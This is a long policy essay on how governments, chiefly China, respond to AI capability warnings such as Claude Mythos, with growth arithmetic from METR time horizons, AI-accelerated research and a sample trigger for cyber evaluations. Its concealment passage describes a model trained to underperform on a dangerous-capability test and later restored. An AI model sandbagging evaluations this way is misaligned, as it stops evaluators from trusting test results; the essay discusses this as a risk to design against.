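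In *China's Mythos Moment*, an article in the Chinese technology newsletter ChinaTalk, one contributor points out that everyone with the expertise to brief the Chinese government on AI also has a stake in the AI race. The American companies that warn Washington have a stake too, but American officials can at least compare their claims with CAISI's published tests and with reports from a hostile press.

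Local governments often pursue the same goal at the same time. In 2017 a company in Wuhan began building a chip factory with a planned investment of 128 billion yuan, nearly as much as the first national fund. The project collapsed without making chips commercially. In October 2020 the national planning agency complained of companies entering the industry with no experience, no technology and no skilled staff. Some duplication is useful, since nobody knows in advance which team will succeed, but the Wuhan project had little chance of success.

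Corruption reached the Big Fund as well. In July 2022 the party's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of Ding Wenwu, who had run it. In 2025 a court gave a suspended death sentence to Zhao Weiguo, the former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip company the fund had supported. Ding's case opened ten weeks before the American controls, so China had to plan its reply while investigators were examining its main chip investor.

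Zhou (2026), in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'*, reports the argument of Huang Ping, an academic in Shenzhen, that rigid bureaucratic performance measures at state universities discourage the most original work. Huang wants leading companies to take over much of the basic research. The 2023 chip initiative moved partly in this direction by excusing favoured companies from performance targets. But relaxing the targets could also make it easier to waste money, as the Wuhan company did.

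### From AlphaGo to the 2017 plan

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by the Google-owned London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one in Seoul. Go is a board game far more popular in East Asia than in the West, and more than 280 million people in China watched the match. Two professors who had advised the Chinese government later told The New York Times that it had been a kind of Sputnik moment for officials.

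| Date | Event | Days after the match |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2016 | Lee loses the final game | 0 |
| 18 May 2016 | Four Chinese agencies issue a three-year AI plan | 64 |
| 12 October 2016 | The White House publishes an AI research strategy | 211 |
| February 2017 | China adds AI to its list of major national science projects | About 340 |
| 20 July 2017 | China publishes its national AI plan | 492 |
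| 15 November 2017 | The science ministry gives four companies leading roles | 610 |

The national plan called for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The ministry then assigned self-driving cars to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. Local governments promised money, including a 100 billion yuan fund that Tianjin announced in May 2018, though Chinese local funds often raise less than they announce.

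China's response to AlphaGo was thorough but not quick. China took 492 days to publish a plan, while the NASA act came 298 days after Sputnik. NASA could build on an existing agency, though, and AlphaGo was not a military threat. Still, the case gives little support to the idea that a one-party state always decides faster.

AlphaGo cannot be the only cause of China's national AI plan. The State Council, China's cabinet, had listed AI as a priority in July 2015, eight months before AlphaGo's match. Officials drafting the plan could also study the American strategy of October 2016. AlphaGo probably made AI a higher priority and agreement easier, much as Sputnik helped people in Washington who already had proposals.

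The plan had mixed effects. The education ministry approved new AI degrees at 35 universities in 2019, and China now trains a large share of the world's AI researchers. But an American company released ChatGPT in 2022, and the Chinese reply that most impressed Washington, DeepSeek-R1, came from a company financed by a private hedge fund rather than from any of the four companies the government chose in 2017.

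### The reaction to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, saying the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access only to selected companies so that they could repair their products first, and nobody in China could get the model legally.

Chinese specialists believed the warning almost at once. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, published within days, found few vocal doubters of Anthropic's description. IDC consulting analysts in China warned that Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies used much of the same vulnerable software but would have to find and fix the flaws themselves. By 28 April, Chinese security experts had also begun to speak up, according to a South China Morning Post report relayed in The Unvarnished AI Gazette's *From scepticism to concern* (2026).

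The first public state actions were much less clear. The table separates them from what companies and universities did.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Action | Days after Mythos | A reply to Mythos? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Hong Kong's monetary authority | Plans a task force on AI cyber risks | At most 23 | Probably |
| 17 April | National cyber emergency team | Issues advice on OpenClaw, an AI agent platform | 10 | No |
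| 16 June | A Tsinghua University centre and a finance forum | Hold a seminar on Mythos | 70 | Yes |
| By 24 June | The security company 360 | Presents two AI security tools | At most 78 | Partly |
| 7 July | Regulators | Reportedly consider limits on foreign access to Chinese models | 91 | Possibly |
| 4 August | Government officials | Reportedly draft sanctions for possible use | 119 | Only in part |
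| 13 August | ByteDance | Is reportedly developing a rival model | 128 | Possibly |
| Mid-September | Minister of state security | Names Mythos as a cyber risk | About 160 | Yes |
| 16 October | Commerce ministry | Proposes export controls on AI technology | 192 | Unclear |

The companies were quicker to present their work as a reply. *Mutually assured disruption* (Shen, 2026) reports that 360's founder, Zhou Hongyi, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon". In June he said that others must not be the only ones to hold such a powerful weapon (Quartz, 2026). According to The Decoder, he admitted that the best Chinese models were 20 to 30 per cent less capable than the best Western ones, but said China could not wait for them to catch up. 360 therefore combined existing models with security experts and automated tools.

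Part of that work predated Mythos. Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* (2026) reported in April that 360 had spent recent months promoting an agent that had found close to 1,000 flaws. According to TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”*, the company said by June that its tool had found 3,432 flaws, of which the government had confirmed 105, or about 3 per cent. Checking takes time, so the unconfirmed flaws may also be real. But 360 sells security products, and a frightening American rival helped it advertise them.

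ByteDance's plan is harder to classify because Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) reports it only briefly, and a company that size would be training a stronger model anyway. By mid-September, Z.ai had also published GLM-5.3, with attack-building skills that Anthropic compared to those of Mythos. Z.ai was evidently working on better models before April, so this too was continued competition more than a reply. *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026) describes how universities began to train more security specialists. They are state institutions, but that does not show that Beijing ordered the training.

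### What the Chinese state did

Nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokerages and technology firms attended the June seminar, according to Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos’ threat to finance* (2026). Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) records that the treasury secretary and the head of the Federal Reserve met the chiefs of large banks in Washington on the day of Anthropic's announcement. The seminar came 70 days after that meeting, but American officials had the great advantage of dealing with a domestic company, and Chinese regulators may have met banks privately before the seminar.

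At a closed meeting in Singapore, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company refused. Telecomlive's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model* reports that American officials thought Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. If they were right, the Chinese government was trying to assess Mythos directly, as CAISI does with Chinese models. Anthropic's refusal left Chinese officials to rely on published descriptions.

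By August Chinese officials were worried that the United States could use Mythos as an offensive weapon, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. They were drafting possible sanctions on American AI companies. But InternetUA's fuller account, *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), says they planned no immediate action against Anthropic and would use the sanctions if Washington moved against Chinese developers. The sanctions were therefore mostly a response to Bessent's threats in July. They would also have done little harm to Anthropic, which does no business in China.

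On 5 August China imposed sanctions and controls on drone exports, which *China hits US with sanctions, drone export curbs ahead of Xi visit* (McCarthy, 2026) describes as retaliation against the United States. The measures were part of the wider trade dispute rather than a reply to Mythos, but they show that Beijing could act when it wanted to, even with President Xi Jinping due to visit the United States on 24 September.

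In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, cited Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China. A day later the internet regulator released a new version of its AI governance framework, which is guidance, not law. Earlier versions appeared in 2024 and 2025, according to *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026), so the new one probably followed a yearly schedule. The foreign ministry also criticized Anthropic that week, but it was responding to the chief executive's call to curb Chinese AI, as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports, and not to the release of Mythos.

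Suspicion of Anthropic may have made Chinese officials slower to accept the threat. In June, the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily dismissed the company's policy proposals in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) quotes a DeepSeek researcher who does not trust Anthropic to share advanced AI with everyone. *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes wider doubt about American warnings. None of this proves that officials doubted what Mythos could do, since people can distrust a company's motives and still believe its test results.

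### The draft export controls

The commerce ministry's proposal of 16 October covers 23 AI technologies, including some related to models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it would restrict deploying certain models abroad but still let foreigners use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

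Mythos may have made the draft controls more urgent, but the public evidence does not show that it caused them. There is good reason to connect the two, because regulators were considering limits on foreign access by early July, when many people expected a Chinese model of similar ability within months, and the ministry listed preventing misuse among its aims. But the draft controls what leaves China, so it would not protect Chinese banks from Mythos. Beijing had also already been trying to keep valuable AI companies at home, and earlier in 2026 it ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, a Chinese start-up.

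They would come too late for GLM-5.3, because anyone could download it before the ministry published its draft. ChinaTalk's contributors had disagreed in July about whether the state would restrict such a model. One gave a 65 per cent chance that it would be released to trusted users first. Another, whose view proved closer for GLM-5.3, had raised his estimate of an open release after Kimi K3 came out with no visible government scrutiny.

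China replied much faster to OpenClaw, an agent platform that became popular there early in 2026. By mid-March the government had told state companies and agencies, including the largest banks, to restrict it on office computers, according to ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* (2026). The April advice recorded in Digital Policy Alert's *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team issued advisory on secure deployment* (2026) continued that effort. Officials could examine OpenClaw and forbid people to install it, but they could do neither with Mythos. The difference in speed therefore reflects the available replies more than the type of government. The US Navy was similarly quick, taking four days to ban DeepSeek. Hong Kong's task force, reported in techpartner.news' *Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking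 risks*, was another reply within an existing regulator's powers.

All of these dates come from public actions, and much of a Chinese reply might be secret. The nuclear programme was highly classified in its early years. Chinese agencies may have started to patch critical systems or build cyber weapons in April without announcing it. The 160 days before Chen's article therefore measure the time to public acknowledgement, not the time to the government's first action.

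### Scarce chips

However quickly Beijing decides, it cannot make its factories produce chips they are incapable of making. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that Horinger, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If each site used its full capacity to train one model, a job that took 30 days at Colossus 2 would take about 430 days at Horinger.

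That comparison covers only two sites. ChinaTalk notes that nobody has a high-confidence estimate of China's total computing power, because satellite pictures do not show which chips a building contains or how busy they are. A developer can also use several smaller sites. But spending plans also suggest an American lead. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or nearly $18 billion a year. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each, according to Chan.

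China is less short of electricity than of advanced chips. Yu puts its energy capacity at twice that of the United States, and since 2022 the government has encouraged data centres in western provinces with cheap power. The Chinese system does this kind of mobilization well because it needs land, transmission lines and patient investment. But a data centre with too few advanced chips adds little computing capacity, however much power it has, just as German shipyards in 1909 could not finish battleships without armour.

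Washington's November 2026 limits on renting chips abroad could make the shortage worse. China's foreign ministry condemned the limits the next day and promised to protect the country's interests, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026). Replacing any lost computing power would take much longer than issuing that response.

### Adoption instead of the frontier

A slow reply to Mythos would make more sense if building the most capable model were not Beijing's main aim. Chan told Congress that Chinese policymakers want AI to improve factories, hospitals, research and public services, and that artificial general intelligence is not their goal. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes a target of integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy by 2030. Brian Tse of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI says officials see AI much as they see electricity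 or the car, as a technology that regulation can keep manageable (Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*, 2026).

On this view, a six-month lag behind the best American models is tolerable because a factory gains more from a cheap model it can install this year than from a better one it cannot get. Beijing adopted the strategy before Mythos, and its leaders did not visibly change it afterwards. That may have been a deliberate choice rather than a failure to respond.

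But it is hard to tell whether China's interest in adoption and efficiency is a choice or a necessity. Chan attributes it partly to a lack of chips and capital, so the country's leaders might aim for the frontier if they had more of both. Their five-year plan, published in March 2026, calls for "extraordinary measures" in technologies such as semiconductors, which suggests that they care about falling behind. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also talk openly about reaching general intelligence.

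The strategy also explains delay in cyber defence less well than delay in building a rival model. Patching software does not require the world's best AI, and a country that wants AI throughout its economy has more systems to protect. The officials who were worried by August had apparently not chosen to ignore Mythos. They may have judged quiet preparation safer than a public reply before the September summit, or they may have had few useful replies available.

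## How far AI can advance during a delay

The harm a delay does depends partly on how much AI improves in the meantime. One common measure of AI progress comes from METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. It estimates each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes in 50% of attempts.

### From timed tasks to a growth rate

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays people with experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to complete tasks as fast as they can, and averages their successful times. A model then attempts each task about six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which one can write as

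p = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task, t is the time a person needs for it, H is the model's time horizon, and k measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, the chance is one half. If k is 1, the model succeeds 80 per cent of the time when t is a quarter of H.

The time horizon measures how difficult a task a model can do, not how long it can work unattended, and models usually finish much faster than people. The human times are for someone new to the project, and a person who already knew the code would need less time. Success also varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

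The time horizons of the best models doubled about every 7 months from 2019 to 2025, according to METR (2026). Growth has since sped up, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 20 November 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

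If that rate continues, time horizons grow during a delay of L months by a factor of

2^(L/3.6)

| Delay | An example of that length | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Testing Kimi K3 | 1.05 times | 1.02 times |
| 49 days | Huawei's phone to the next US chip controls | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 8 months | CAISI's estimate of DeepSeek V4's lag | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
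| 24 months | First money for a new Pentagon programme | About 100 times | 11 times |

The last row simply multiplies 27 hours by a hundred and is not a forecast. The result, 2,700 hours, is well over a year of full-time work, and METR has no set of tasks that long to check the trend against. In January 2026, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest.

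Small errors in the doubling time also matter more as the delay grows. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reports a reanalysis that allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take humans, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. An error of 10 per cent either way would put the eight-month figure between 4.1 and 5.5, which hardly matters to a policymaker, but it would put the 24-month figure between 67 and 170.

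### What the formula assumes

The formula treats every doubling as an equal step, which is doubtful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models passed that easy stretch long ago, and the relationship between task length and difficulty is more regular beyond it, so the problem affects the historical trend more than the current one.

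The formula also assumes that the rival improves as fast as the models METR has measured, which are mostly American but include some Chinese ones, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. A chip shortage could make Chinese progress slower than the formula implies, but distillation could help Chinese developers keep up.

Even if the rate is right, the formula gives the growth in the rival's ability and not in its lead, because the other side's companies improve during the delay too. Suppose the rival's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the other side's every 4.5 months. The ratio between them then grows by

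2^(L/3.6 − L/4.5) = 2^(L/18)

so it takes 18 months to double. After 24 months the rival's time horizon is about 100 times as long as before, but its advantage has grown only 2.5 times. The first number matters more to a bank whose old software has to withstand whatever attackers can do by then. For the balance of power between two states, the second is the better guide.

Finally, the formula is relevant to power only if the ability to do longer tasks brings greater power. Even forecasters who have relied on time horizons are wary of this assumption. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what time horizon would let a company do without human programmers, or whether any finite one would.

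### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones, so the doubling time could shrink further. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

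That conclusion rests largely on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on it were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current speed-up. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the speed-up, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

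Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its release could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to take much of the assessment on trust. A foreign government would have the same difficulty judging how fast the company was moving, and would probably notice the speed-up only when better models came out.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) is from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its *AI 2027* scenario. The group calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the old rate, which is roughly the old rate plus 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. Three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speed-up by November. All of them now expect that AI will probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to the best human researchers,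 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their various methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. But METR's assessment was their most important source, so their forecast should not count as separate evidence that research has sped up.

OpenAI's figures are independent of METR's and more mixed. In its November report *Research acceleration* (2026), the company estimated that agents completed 46 per cent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks its staff gave them in October, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI had cautioned in a September report with the same main title as the November one that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of research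 activity.

METR's November trend, a doubling every 3.6 months, already includes much of the speed-up so far, so dividing 3.6 by 1.7 or 1.9 would count much of it twice. If research became s times as fast as it is now, and the growth of time horizons sped up by the same factor, the doubling time would be 3.6/s months. If s were 1.5, time horizons would double every 2.4 months. They would grow about tenfold in 8 months, instead of 4.7 times, and about a thousandfold in 24 months.

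The speed-up might also compound, with each better model shortening the work on the next. If each doubling took 10 per cent less time than the one before, starting from 3.6 months, the time horizon would grow 5.2 times over 8 months, hardly more than at a steady rate, but about 1,400 times over 24 months instead of 100. The same arithmetic gives an infinite time horizon after 36 months, so something would have to slow the growth before then. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) writes that a "naive extrapolation" of compounding growth leads to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

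Progress may slow somewhat. Epoch AI found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Research also takes judgement about what is worth trying. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI tests, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. If people still have to choose the experiments, faster coding will speed up research by less than the coding figures suggest.

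### From capability to output and military strength

A model can do well on METR's tasks and still be much less useful in a real workplace. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based time horizons with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal ones and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam had to convert scores from one index into time horizons, so the exact ratios are uncertain. A constant gap would not affect the growth formula, so his more serious finding is that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implied, though four months is a short period for judging a trend.

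*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on what happens after code is written. The study covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and compares those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, coding activity rose by 180 per cent, the number of projects by 50 per cent and the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. App stores received more new apps, but total use of new apps did not increase.

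Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In a simple version with equal weights, where A is AI's output, H is human effort and both start at 1,

final output = (½A^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

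Doubling A raises final output by 21 per cent, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26 per cent. Unless H also rises, any further increase in A adds less than one percentage point. The equal weights are illustrative, but with an elasticity this low, the gain from raising A alone is limited whatever the weights.

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck in 718 firms. After the firms adopted AI agents, code reviews took longer and more of the changes needed revision. This limit could rise if AI also took over reviewing. The researchers quoted in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* expect better models to ease the bottlenecks.

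Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software. The losses are probably larger for most military uses, since an armed force has to buy equipment, test it, train people and change its plans before a better model adds to its strength. A rival could therefore have a model several times as capable for a year or more while its army changes little. The same obstacles would slow the government's reply, so they help a late government only if the rival is no better at overcoming them.

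Cyber attacks are an exception because they need few of these stages. A criminal can download a model such as Kimi K3 without going through procurement. Delay is therefore more dangerous in cyber defence than the figures for software releases suggest.

### Recoverable and decisive leads

A recoverable lead is one the other side can make up later, even if catching up is expensive. A decisive lead lets its holder block the other side's reply, so the other side can no longer catch up.

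Rivals have so far been able to recover from falling behind in AI. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the American leaders despite chip controls, and OpenAI responded to Gemini 3 within weeks. Even the American monopoly on atomic weapons, which looked far more dangerous to the Soviet Union than any benchmark score does to a rival today, ended after four years when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb. Banning the sale of EUV machines to China comes closer to using a lead to block a rival's response, but the ban has limited Chinese chipmaking without stopping it.

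An AI lead might become decisive if a developer's models did most of its research and improved it faster than anyone else could follow. The developer's government might also use the models to disable the computers a rival needed to catch up. But a decisive lead is less likely because AI gains are slow to turn into military strength and can be stolen. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains an automated researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself, although stolen model weights are of limited use without enough chips to run them.

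If a government can still close a rival's lead later, it has no fixed deadline for responding. It can accept another month of delay if what it learns or saves in that month is worth more than the added exposure. A two-year delay may be tolerable for a programme to modernize military logistics, while two months may be too long to leave hospitals open to a known kind of attack.

A reply is useless if it takes effect after a rival's lead has become decisive. Suppose two sides start level and a lead becomes decisive once one side's time horizon is four times as long as the other's. With doubling times of 3.6 and 4.5 months, this takes 36 months, which leaves time to spare for a reply that needs a two-year budget cycle. If AI-assisted research cuts the leader's doubling time to 2.4 months while the other side's stays at 4.5, it takes only about 10 months. The two-year budget cycle would then be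 far too slow, but a new export control in 49 days would still be in time.

The threshold of four is invented, and nobody knows whether a real one exists. A government that thought the deadline equally likely to fall at any time in the next 36 months would have a two-in-three chance of missing it with a 24-month reply, and less than a 5 per cent chance with a 49-day one. Each extra month would add almost 3 percentage points to the risk. If the government thought there was only a 10 per cent chance that a decisive lead was possible, each extra month would add about 0.3 points. Because the loss would be permanent, even that small added risk could justify spending a good deal to reply sooner.

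## Deciding on a reply before the warning comes

A government can prepare much of its reply before it knows what it will be replying to. Officials can draft rules, obtain legal powers or set money aside in a quiet year, then adapt these when a rival makes a gain. Davis thought strategic warning should help leaders choose which general threats to prepare for before any specific sign of danger appears. He compared this to a homeowner who pays for locks, lights and an alarm without knowing whether a burglar will ever come.

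### What a government can prepare

A written trigger specifies a measurement and the action it requires. It shortens the decision step because leaders argue about the threshold beforehand, much as the two-power standard gave British politicians an agreed measure in 1909. The Pentagon has a trigger for its own costs under a law known as Nunn–McCurdy. If the unit cost of a major weapon rises at least 25 per cent above its current baseline, the Pentagon must end the programme unless the defence secretary certifies that it is essential and meets several other conditions. The air force reported such a breach for its Sentinel missile in January 2024. By July the estimated cost had risen 81 per cent, and the Pentagon certified the programme and kept it. The trigger forced a review within six months, but officials could still choose the outcome.

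When a legislature grants powers in advance, the government does not have to wait for a new law, as Norway found in the Bergen case. In 2015 Congress authorized the Department of Homeland Security to issue emergency computer security orders to civilian federal agencies. On 13 December 2020 the public learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds network software. That same day CISA, part of the department, ordered agencies to disconnect the software by noon the next day. The law allowed a quick reply once the attack was known, but it had not helped the government detect the code, which the hackers had been distributing since the spring.

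Reserve funds shorten the wait for money. In February 2016 President Obama asked Congress for about $1.9 billion to fight the Zika virus, and 220 days passed before he signed a law providing $1.1 billion. Congress later created a reserve fund for outbreaks. In late January 2020, soon after doctors confirmed the first American case of COVID-19, health officials could draw on $105 million from it. The first emergency spending law followed on 6 March and provided $8.3 billion, about 80 times as much. A reserve of that size pays for the first weeks of a reply, and the legislature still decides on the rest of the spending.

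Britain had a draft law ready for the same pandemic. After a 2016 exercise that simulated an influenza outbreak, officials wrote a bill of emergency measures, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act. Ministers introduced the act on 19 March 2020 and it became law six days later, which left members of Parliament only days to examine more than 300 pages. The draft also reflected what officials had expected in 2016. It did not supply the legal basis for England's lockdown, which ministers ordered under a 1984 public health law. A draft rule on AI models would go out of date much faster, so someone would have to revise it every few months.

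The last method is to take a small step early, while leaders are still deciding whether to believe the warning. In July 1914 the British fleet had assembled off Portland for a practice mobilization and was about to disperse. On 26 July, with Austria-Hungary and Serbia close to war, the Admiralty ordered it to stay together. The order took little effort, threatened nobody directly, and would have been easy to withdraw. When Britain declared war nine days later, the main fleet was already at its northern base. Comparable steps after an AI warning would be extra testing, or letters that suspend a few export licences, like those the Commerce Department sent to SMIC's suppliers in 2023.

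### A sample trigger for a foreign AI model

The trigger below is invented, but its first measurement is one that CAISI and UK AISI used on Kimi K3.

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Within 7 days of getting access, CAISI gives the model ten attempts at the 32-step attack on a simulated company network. At least five must succeed. |
| Confirming test | Within 7 more days, UK AISI repeats the test on a different network that no developer has seen. At least five of ten attempts must again succeed, and reviewers must find no cheating. |
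| Official responsible | The director of CISA, or the deputy if the director is away |
| Deadline | 48 hours after the confirming result |
| First action | Order civilian agencies to repair a listed set of software flaws within 14 days, and send the list to banks, hospitals and utilities |
| If the director declines | Written reasons go to the responsible House and Senate committees before the deadline |
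| Cancellation | The order lapses after 60 days unless the director renews it, and ends at once if testers find an error that brings either score below five |

Getting from access to action would take at most 16 days. K3 would not have set off this trigger, since it completed the attack only once in ten attempts. The two best American models, which completed it six and seven times, would have passed the first test.

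Ten attempts is a small sample, so luck affects the result. A model that succeeds 30 per cent of the time in the long run has about a 15 per cent chance of reaching five out of ten. If it has to do so twice, the chance falls to about 2 per cent. But a more dangerous model that succeeds 60 per cent of the time would have an 83 per cent chance of passing a single test and only a 70 per cent chance of passing both. Running more attempts is a better remedy. With a single test of 40 attempts and a threshold of 20, the weaker model would pass less than 1 per cent of the time and the stronger one about 93 per cent.

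Repeating the test would not correct a misleading benchmark, because the same error would affect every attempt. If a developer had trained its model on CAISI's network, the model could score ten out of ten and still be poor at attacking anything else. The confirming test therefore uses a new network. Both networks might still be easier to attack than a real company's, but the first action would do little harm in that case, because the flaws would need repairing anyway.

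Concealment is harder to guard against. A developer could keep its best model private, leaving CAISI nothing to test. It could also release a version trained to do badly at this attack and restore the skill later. A developer that knew the threshold might stop just below it, as Nvidia did when it slowed the connections on its chips to stay within the American limits of 2022. The government could keep the details of the networks secret and add a second way to start the clock, such as evidence that criminals had used the model to break into several organizations.

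An official may also decline to act, as happened with the sanctions clause of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. If a party told the United Nations Security Council that Iran was in serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them off. Because the return was the default, no permanent member could veto it. Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later, although Russia and China disputed their legality. But Iran's first clear breach, exceeding its uranium stockpile limit, had come by 1 July 2019, more than six years before the notice. The three governments had reasons to wait, because they hoped to save the agreement, and the 30-day limit applied only once a party gave notice.

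The sample trigger could use the same default, with the repair order taking effect unless the director cancelled it. The default would be sensible for software repairs but much more dangerous for sanctions.

### Making officials take a warning seriously

Davis suggested, as an idea for debate, that the officials responsible for defences help analysts choose which threats to study and follow the trends with them. This seems likely to make officials more willing to believe a warning, since a director who has already agreed that five successful attacks would be alarming will find it awkward to dismiss them later.

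A more common proposal is to appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view. In 1990, Charles Schwenk combined the results of earlier experiments and found that groups generally made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that sincere dissent worked better than role-played dissent and prompted more original thinking. People may discount an objection if they know the speaker has to make it. These were laboratory experiments, often with students, and the participants had no careers or policies to protect.

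Israel has tried the method for decades. After the surprise attack of 1973, its military intelligence service gave a small department the task of arguing against accepted estimates. The department still existed in October 2023, when the service failed to anticipate Hamas's attack. That failure shows that a permanent devil's advocate does not reliably overturn a strong consensus, though the department may have prevented smaller mistakes.

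Independent review can make an estimate worse if the reviewers share a bias. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside experts, known as Team B, examine its secret evidence on Soviet strategy. Most of them already believed that the agency was too complacent. The panel concluded that the CIA had badly underestimated Soviet ambitions. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 new Backfire bombers by early 1984, but the actual number was less than half that. When the panel found no evidence of a new Soviet way to detect submarines, it suggested that the Soviet Union might have deployed one in secret.

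Asking several people separately and averaging their answers has better support. David Mandel and colleagues tested this in 2018 with 50 intelligence analysts, half of whom had learned a structured method for comparing hypotheses. Averaging the analysts' probability estimates improved them, but the structured method did not. For AI, a second laboratory that designs its own tests is probably more useful than a colleague assigned to disagree with the first laboratory. The people who choose the second laboratory should not already want a particular answer.

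### July 1914 and the case against automatic replies

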